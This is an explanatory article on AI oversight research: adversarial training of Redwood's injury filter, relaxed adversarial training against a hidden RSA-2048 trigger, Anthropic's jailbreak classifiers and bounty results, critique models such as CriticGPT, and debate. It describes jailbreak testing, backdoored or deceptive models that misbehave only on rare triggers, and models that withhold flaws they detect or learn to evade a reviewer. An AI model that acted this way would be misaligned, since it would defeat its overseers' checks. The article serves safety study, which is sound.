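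- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful attacks. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which is much quicker than inventing new ones. Only about a fifth of the 12,514 examples turned out to contain an injury.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score. The other offered plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This gave another 4,904 examples.

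The researchers removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so that a later classifier could not do better merely because it was trained on more text. They also tried to train a language model as an attacker, as DeepMind had done, but failed.

### Two misses and thirteen minutes

To test the classifier on ordinary text, contractors labeled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. In its first announcement, Redwood estimated a failure rate of about 0.003% before adversarial training and 0.002% after it. The error bars were wide, and the team concluded that the training had neither hurt nor helped performance on ordinary text. The revised paper shows no difference, with two injuries missed before adversarial training and two after it.

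Two misses are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Redwood would have needed about two million labeled snippets to reliably distinguish a rate of 2 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000, which would have cost several hundred thousand dollars at roughly 33 cents a label.

To test the classifiers under attack, the researchers randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day without telling them which one they had. The researchers divided the total time by the number of successful attacks.

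| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a failure with the tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The filter was already excellent on ordinary text, and adversarial training made no measurable difference there. It was weak under attack, and although adversarial training doubled the time needed to beat it, a contractor could still do so by hand in under an hour. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his AXRP interview. The team had hoped for a filter that almost never failed in either test.

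Redwood also estimated that, at a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by random sampling would require labeling about 30,000 snippets and cost about \$10,000. A contractor using the tools found one in 13 minutes, for about \$8.

A reader objected that this comparison changes two things, because the contractors had tools and were also looking for failures. Even without tools, the reader argued, they would surely have beaten random sampling. Redwood had not timed unaided contractors, so it ran a follow-up experiment, shown in the last row of the table. At the same hourly pay, the 20 minutes they took to find a failure costs about \$12. Deliberate search therefore made a failure about 800 times cheaper to find, and the tools cut the cost by only another third.

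The \$10,000 and the \$8 also paid for different kinds of failure. Random sampling finds failures that a reader of the stories could well have met. The contractors could write the last sentence themselves, including sentences the writing model would hardly ever produce, so some of the failures they found might never have occurred in use.

### How much the doubling was worth

The failures that contractors found also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten snippets that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each snippet had fooled. The worst snippet for the first classifier referred to a character losing his only hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

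But Redwood had asked the contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, which rewarded borderline cases. A researcher later used the same tools to look for something worse. After about 40 minutes he had a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

A further check showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. With the threshold at 50%, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although most of them contained an injury. The researchers blamed the small model and the lack of examples. They also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to flag the contractors' writing style, which would not help against attackers who wrote differently.

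The final classifier caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions, and the attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on those versions. Training on old failures had apparently fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

Redwood later added a note to its first announcement, saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. The team did not conclude that adversarial training fails. It had retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tools, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks for weeks, and it had not paid them to find the most serious injuries. The task was also a poor choice in one respect, because a small model can fail simply by not realising that a sentence implies a death. A larger model would miss fewer deaths, but that would teach researchers little about how to restrain a capable model that understands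 what it is doing.

### Failures that nobody can trigger

Adversarial training needs an input to train on, so it cannot reach a failure that depends on a rare hash. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives another example, RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A model could check its input for these primes and misbehave only when it found them. Checking a candidate pair takes one multiplication, but to trigger the failure, testers would have to factor the number themselves, which is far beyond anyone's present ability. If someone later published the primes, they might appear in the model's input during ordinary use.

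Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed, lets the adversary describe a situation instead of constructing it. The description is called a pseudo-input, and here it would be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave in such a situation, and training penalises the model accordingly. If $\alpha$ is the description and $x$ an input the model meets in use, the quantity to estimate is roughly

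$$P(\alpha \text{ holds for } x) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha \text{ holds for } x).$$

The first factor is the chance that the model ever receives the primes, and the second is the chance that it then misbehaves. An overseer can try to estimate both without having the primes. Because the overseer can't run the model on primes it doesn't have, it must estimate the second from the model's internals, which requires much better tools for reading them.

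Christiano set two conditions: it must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model would misbehave, if one exists. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on inputs defined by its misbehavior. The formula already deals with part of this problem, since a description that almost never holds in use adds almost nothing to the penalty.

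Relaxed adversarial training is partly circular because the overseer, which has to be at least as capable as the model, would be built from the model itself, with extra help. A deceptive model might therefore oversee itself leniently. One suggested remedy is to use an older version that the developers still trust and, if something has gone wrong, to search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. Redwood called relaxed adversarial training a promising direction but did not test it in the injury project.

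The same essay works out what clean tests are worth against a model that misbehaves at random, with no trigger at all. Suppose it has behaved acceptably $n$ times in training and will act $m$ times in use, on inputs of exactly the same kind. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

If the model is used as many times as there were training steps, that is about one half. The clean record is reassuring only if the model will act far less often in use than it did in training, but a popular chatbot acts far more often in use.

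### Constitutional Classifiers

Redwood's filter could reject half of the sentences it checked because rejecting a sentence did almost no harm. Rejecting that much in a chatbot would deny answers to people with innocent questions, such as a student asking about chemistry. Anthropic faced this problem when it built filters to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

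The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests written to make the model ignore its safety training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. A beginner trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers at many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is of limited use.

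Training begins with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the filter should allow and block. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Programs translate and paraphrase these and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another language model writes new attacks. The researchers add many harmless requests so that the filter also learns what to allow. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

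The first version used one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's reply. The reply classifier runs while Claude is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate is too high. The user has already seen everything up to that point, so some harmful text can get through if the system stops the reply too late. The system can also cut off a harmless reply by mistake.

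### What the first red teamers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to use one strategy to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

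None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. One report at first looked like a complete success because of an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the chatbot. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

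The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat website. A developer could not have sold a chatbot that refused so much, so the red-team result showed only that a very strict filter is hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version for chemical weapons that needed less compute. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which could be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a test with machine-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. People had not attacked this version when the paper came out. The paper's abstract reports the 0.38-point increase in the same paragraph as the 4,720 hours of human attacks, but those attacks were on the earlier system.

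A developer needs to measure both how often jailbreaks get past a filter and how often the same filter refuses harmless requests, because it could reduce the first rate to zero by refusing everything or the second by refusing nothing. A sample of real traffic is enough to measure false refusals, but measuring the jailbreak rate requires attackers who try to get past the filter.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a public demonstration designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of \$55,000.

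The difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 could easily be due to chance. If attackers had found universal jailbreaks of the prototype at the demonstration's rate, 4,720 hours would have produced 1.3 on average, and none about 28% of the time. The two tests also used different questions and attackers. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered it.

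Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a strategy that works on some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a partial answer with a simple model. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process, which was the best participant's result. The attacker would then get ten detailed answers in a row about 0.6% of the time. But the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. In their own exercise, participants got past the safeguards on the easiest question in over 30 reports and on the hardest in four. Willison's objection holds for an attacker who already knows most of the process, since that attacker may need only one of the easy answers.

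### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists the extra computation and the refusals as drawbacks of the first system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both and to fix weaknesses that further red teaming had found.

The first change was to have one classifier read the reply together with the question. This made the filter harder to beat but increased its compute use by half. The next change added a classifier that uses less compute to check everything first and pass on only what looks suspicious. Because this first classifier never refuses anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without affecting users.

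In the final version, the classifier that needs less compute is a linear probe, which uses numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score each token. For one medium-sized open model, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at token $t$ by

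$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the last sixteen tokens and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token that the probe rates as harmless gets almost no weight, so the shared opening hardly counts. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, and training corrects it.

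The researchers had people attack four systems. They counted a high-risk finding whenever one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows compute use relative to the older design.

| System | Added computing cost | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
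|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier in front | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front (final version) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, which the filter scored without acting on the result. It would refuse about 500 requests in a million, while the 2025 prototype would have refused 440,000. It refuses slightly more than the two systems above it in the table, so part of the large reduction in computation came from tolerating more refusals of users' requests.

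The red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Their one high-risk finding took 30 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but it rests on very few findings. The older design and the final version had fourteen in total. If both were equally easy to beat, the final version would still have had at most one of them about 15% of the time, because it faced fewer attempts. Chance would often produce a larger difference than the one between the last two rows of the table. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The table is good evidence that the final version needs far less computation and refuses few requests, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat.

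The time it takes to find a failure also depends on who is looking. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the attacks that had worked on the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

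### Tests by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also says the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. This supports the developers' claim that safeguards have become harder to beat, but comparing whole models does not show how much of the gain came from filters.

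Protection still varies from company to company, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It also varies by subject. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours of work, while getting other kinds of harmful content took 10 minutes.

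## Models trained to point out flaws in a given answer

The people who attacked Claude's filters could learn whether they had succeeded, because Anthropic compared the answers they obtained with those of an unprotected model. Most answers have nothing to be compared with. To find out whether a summary of a long story is accurate, someone has to read the story, and people who read quickly miss things. A critique can save the reader much of that work. Suppose a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, and a critic writes that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The reader only has to add 5 and 9 and check that nothing carries over from the digits to the right.

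Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, which are harder to check than arithmetic, and measured how many more flaws people found with its help (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022).

### Summaries with and without critiques

Each task consisted of a passage and a question about one aspect of it. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the passage ends with "Minecraft Steve". The question is about the setting, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

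Paid workers called labelers wrote example summaries and critiques and judged whether critiques were helpful. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate all of this work, so the critic had no more ability or knowledge than the model whose summaries it criticised.

For the main experiment, the researchers collected summaries written by the model, summaries written honestly by labelers, and summaries in which labelers deliberately included a flaw that would be hard to detect. Six other labelers then looked for flaws, with two assigned to each kind of summary, one with help and one without. Those with help saw up to eight critiques and could adopt one with a click.

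With the model's help, labelers reported about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Labelers did not save time, because they spent slightly longer writing down the additional flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose.

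Labelers may also have reported more flaws because they accepted critiques that sounded plausible but were wrong. The misleading summaries offered a way to check this, since their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. If the railway's clerk improved that much, the company's measured failure rate would rise from 5.4% to 9%, while the true rate is 20%.

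The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each complaint was valid. They accepted 73% of the complaints that labelers made alone and 71% of those made with help. Help raised the number of valid complaints from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but since the share accepted barely changed, the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

People could do this task in about ten minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how much critiques would help with work that people cannot judge at all. Saunders and colleagues also had no independent way to tell whether a summary was good. Two labelers comparing critiques agreed only about 75% of the time.

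People found fewer flaws in the summaries that larger models wrote, yet these models were better at criticising their own summaries than small models were at criticising theirs. Even the best model's critiques were less helpful than those people wrote.

### Writing an answer, detecting a flaw and stating it

When a critique misses a flaw, the model may have no information that the answer is bad, or it may have that information and leave it out of the critique. To distinguish these cases, the researchers measured three abilities on the same scale:

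- For generation, the model writes one answer.
- For discrimination, the model writes two answers and estimates the probability that each contains a flaw. The researchers keep the one with the lower probability.
- For critique, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe flaw.

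The scores depend on the quality of the answers that remain. One measure is how often people prefer the kept answer to the model's ordinary answer. If the model cannot tell good answers from bad, it picks at random and scores 50%. With two answers of unequal quality, a perfect choice scores 75%. Half the time the better answer is the ordinary one, which ties with itself and counts as half a win, and half the time it is the other one, which wins. For $N$ answers, the highest possible score is

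$$1 - \frac{1}{2N}.$$

The discriminator-critique gap is the model's discrimination score minus its critique score. A positive gap means the model is better at detecting bad answers than at telling people what is wrong with them. For example, it might assign a program a 90% chance of being faulty while its critique mentions only the layout. A reader who relied on critiques would then miss information the model has. If the gap is zero or negative, asking for critiques gets at least as much out of the model as asking for a probability.

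The gap was positive on summaries and stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues also tried artificial tasks where a program could check every answer and critique. The gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and for exam questions about a text. It may have shrunk with model size on most of these tasks, but it grew on the exam questions. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not state in critiques.

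Two features of the method distort the gap in opposite directions. A discriminator can score well without detecting any flaw, for instance by recognising the writing style of a careless labeler. This widens the gap even though the model isn't withholding any flaw it could have stated. The gap also narrows because a person throws out invalid complaints before the critiques are scored, so the model can guess without penalty.

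### Small, but not shrinking

Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, later took a more hopeful view. His essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* calls the gap "surprisingly small". His team had since struggled to produce a clear case of the problem, either in toy tasks or in a set of programs they had made for the purpose. He asked why the problem was so hard to show if models really failed to report much of what they could detect. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size.

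The paper and the essay emphasise different features of the same measurement. A small gap suggests that the models of 2022 pointed out most of the flaws they could detect, and if the gap is also constant, making models larger will probably not be enough to close it. Both conclusions assume that the discriminator's score captures the model's information about flaws. Leike had argued that it should, because training would make the discriminator use any simple signal inside the model that helped it predict flaws.

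A later experiment that Leike also worked on casts doubt on this assumption. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained discriminators to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The discriminator had therefore failed to draw out knowledge that a critic could state, so a small gap may mean only that the discriminator is poor. The researchers tentatively concluded that training discriminators was not enough to measure what a model knows, and left the gap to future work.

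### Bugs planted to train a critic

Leike is optimistic because he thinks judging work is generally easier than producing it. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes at least a few months, while he estimates that its reviewers spend around 12 hours on it in total. Yet two committees that judge the same papers agree on whether to accept them 77% of the time. He expects judging to be harder when someone has hidden the flaw on purpose. A malicious system could plant a weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the code.

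To train CriticGPT, a critic model of the GPT-4 family, McAleese and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written for users' requests. For each bug, the contractors wrote an explanation as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also ran an existing critic on the program three times, and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

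The same contractor then ranked three critiques from models and his own explanation. He rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or raised trivial ones. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Its score was the reward in reinforcement learning, so CriticGPT learned to write critiques that contractors would rank highly. The reward did not directly measure whether a critique was true.

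The planted bug makes the ranking more reliable. Most unaltered answers have no severe bug, and contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of such an answer was better. They agreed more when they knew of a definite bug, because they could check each critique for it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

When contractors plant bugs, they keep the user's request the same and replace ChatGPT's answer with a worse one, so the exercise doesn't show which requests make ChatGPT fail or how often it fails. For the critic, however, the altered program is an input. A contractor who searches for a bug that the critic misses is red-teaming the critic, and training the critic on those bugs is adversarial training of a judge. Leike lists planted flaws and red teaming as separate ways to measure progress. Planted flaws are used to measure how well people can tell altered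 answers from unaltered ones, and red teaming is used to measure how much time and effort it takes to make a system fail.

### A folder with a similar name

One of the paper's examples shows what a critique can add. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT writes one that works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with the text `/safedir`. This looks right, and if a reviewer tries `/home/passwords.txt`, the function correctly rejects it.

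CriticGPT flags the check as insecure, partly because someone could use a directory with a similar name. The reviewer can confirm this with the path `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`. The program opens this file, even though it is in a different folder, because its path also begins with `/safedir`.

The critique recommends a function that compares paths folder by folder, which would fix this. It also warns about symbolic links, shortcuts that can sit inside `/safedir` and lead to a file elsewhere. The recommended function compares only the names in the path and does not follow links, so a reviewer who accepted the whole comment would still have left that second hole open. CriticGPT also lists the program's read-only file access as a problem, though the user never asked to write to files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstates the other problems in this program.

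### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, and also more likely to include some that do not exist. The researchers controlled this trade-off by having CriticGPT produce 28 versions of its critique and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on and $\lambda$ is a setting. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a model such as ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each one.

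For comparison, the researchers had contractors write critiques without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically took 50 minutes. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely outperform the model, but these were the contractors OpenAI used to check ChatGPT's answers.

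The planted bugs may also have favored CriticGPT, which had trained on similar ones. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison on mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. This set is also biased, since it contains only mistakes that a person had already noticed. On these mistakes, the version of CriticGPT without the search over 28 critiques could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

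In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often deleting comments and less often adding them. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the contractors' own. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to a person's 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time, a difference too small to rank one above the other. The main reason to keep a person involved is therefore that it reduces false complaints.

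CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Selection probably explains some of this difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

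Most of these results depend on people's opinions of critiques. One experiment instead measured whether critiques helped people reach the right decision. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems. In each pair, one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. The researchers suspected this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They did not test a critic with more computing power.

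McAleese and colleagues ultimately wanted better training data and, through it, a better model. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to both. They did not test this by training one version of ChatGPT with the critic's help and another without, which would have been expensive. They also warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce consistent biases of their own.

### A code reviewer in daily use

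CriticGPT saw one short piece of code at a time and could not run it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search an entire code base and run programs. The reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

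Programmers can ignore a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the usual terms, the company put precision (the share of comments that are right) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs caught). It wanted comments with a high value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

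Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is what a correct comment saves, and the other two terms in $C$ are the losses from checking a comment and from being misled by a wrong one. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 15/70 chance of being correct, or about 21%. But if fixing a spelling mistake in a private notebook saves only 2 minutes, pointing it out isn't worthwhile even if the comment is certainly correct, because checking it takes 5.

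People rated several code reviewers on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. With access to the rest of the code, it found more of these problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically for reviewing, made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

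When OpenAI used the reviewer internally, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This doesn't measure precision, because a busy programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but people who react may differ from those who don't. Neither figure shows how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that real use revealed complexities that fixed tests had missed.

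The reviewer is the same underlying model as Codex, the system that writes code, so it may have the same blind spots. When OpenAI looked for signs of this, it found that authors made a change after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But these figures cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they exclude any flaws it missed because of a shared blind spot.

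Testing the reviewer on bugs that people have already confirmed gives a better view of what it misses. In one such test, it found more of the bugs in human-written code than of the bugs in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when the researchers gave it less computation. This doesn't prove that the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, because the two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty. The test also leaves out any bug that nobody has found.

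OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the automatic checks it uses when training Codex to write code. OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms from those checks because no programmer has to read them, and the checks can use information about the task that a reviewer of real code lacks. If Codex trained against the reviewer that programmers see, it might learn to avoid that reviewer's objections, for example by writing overcautious code. The company also worries that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee. It reports that code that had passed review needed fewer bug fixes later, but gives no figures.

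### Weak critics for stronger models

All of these critics were about as capable as the models they criticised. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (June 2026) asked whether a smaller model could help a larger one. They argued that a weak critic may only need to suggest checking a boundary case, without solving the problem or finding the error, as long as the suggestion does not mislead.

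In the first test, which involved no training, a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 43 on its first attempt and 45 after criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 24 by itself. With another pair of models, the score rose by 1.5 percentage points on difficult science questions and by 10.5 points, from 61.6% to 72.1%, on a test of following instructions.

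The revised answers had an advantage unrelated to the critic, because the strong model got a second try at each question. Jin and colleagues did not test how well the model would do if it revised without a critique. Saunders and colleagues had made that comparison for summaries. They found that revising with a carefully selected critique was better than revising without one, but choosing the best of eight revisions made without critiques may have been better still.

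One of the 2026 results suggests that the second try mattered. The researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They gave the model 16 attempts at each instruction and counted it as a success if any attempt was right. The model succeeded on 78% of instructions without critiques, 88% with the harmful critiques and 91% with ordinary ones, so most of the gain remained even when the critiques were harmful. On the science questions, however, the harmful critiques removed the gain.

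The researchers then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. For each token in an answer, they compared two predictions of what comes next, one by the model alone and one by the same model after reading the critique. Training reduced the difference,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $f$ is the critique, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for each possible continuation. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each training step adjusts only the prediction made without the critique, so the model learns to write what it would have written with one.

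The average score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still 68.7% at the end of training. On 121 science questions that the model had not trained on, the score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The paper's main text reports the peak. A developer could only have chosen to stop training there by checking scores on the test questions, and choosing that way makes the score look better than it would be on new questions.

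The method also requires known correct answers. Jin and colleagues trained on a critique only if they found that it was relevant and that the strong model's revised answer was correct. The supervision as a whole was therefore not weak, even when the critic was. For questions whose answers nobody can check, a developer would need another way to tell good critiques from misleading ones.

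## Two models arguing over the same question before a judge

A critique can mislead, and a reader who cannot check an answer may be unable to check the critique either. Another model could look for flaws in the critique, and the model that wrote it could then reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed turning this exchange into a game for training AI systems. Two models argue over the same question, a person picks the winner, and both models learn from the result.

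### Down to the last disputed point

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing as the winner of this zero-sum game.

These opposed rewards should encourage honesty. If Alice makes a false claim, Bob can win by exposing it, and if Bob attacks a true claim, Alice can win by defending it. The debaters search for errors so the judge doesn't have to. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

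One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Whenever Bob disputes one of her counts, she has to split it into counts for two halves:

- Alice says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
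- Alice says there is one from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
- Alice says there is one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second of these.
- Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her two counts had to add up to the disputed total, so at least one of them would still have been wrong. The judge checked a few sums and one number. For the primes below a million, twenty splits would be enough.

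Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In another example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. The judge only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, without comparing beaches and climates.

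### What a judge could settle in theory

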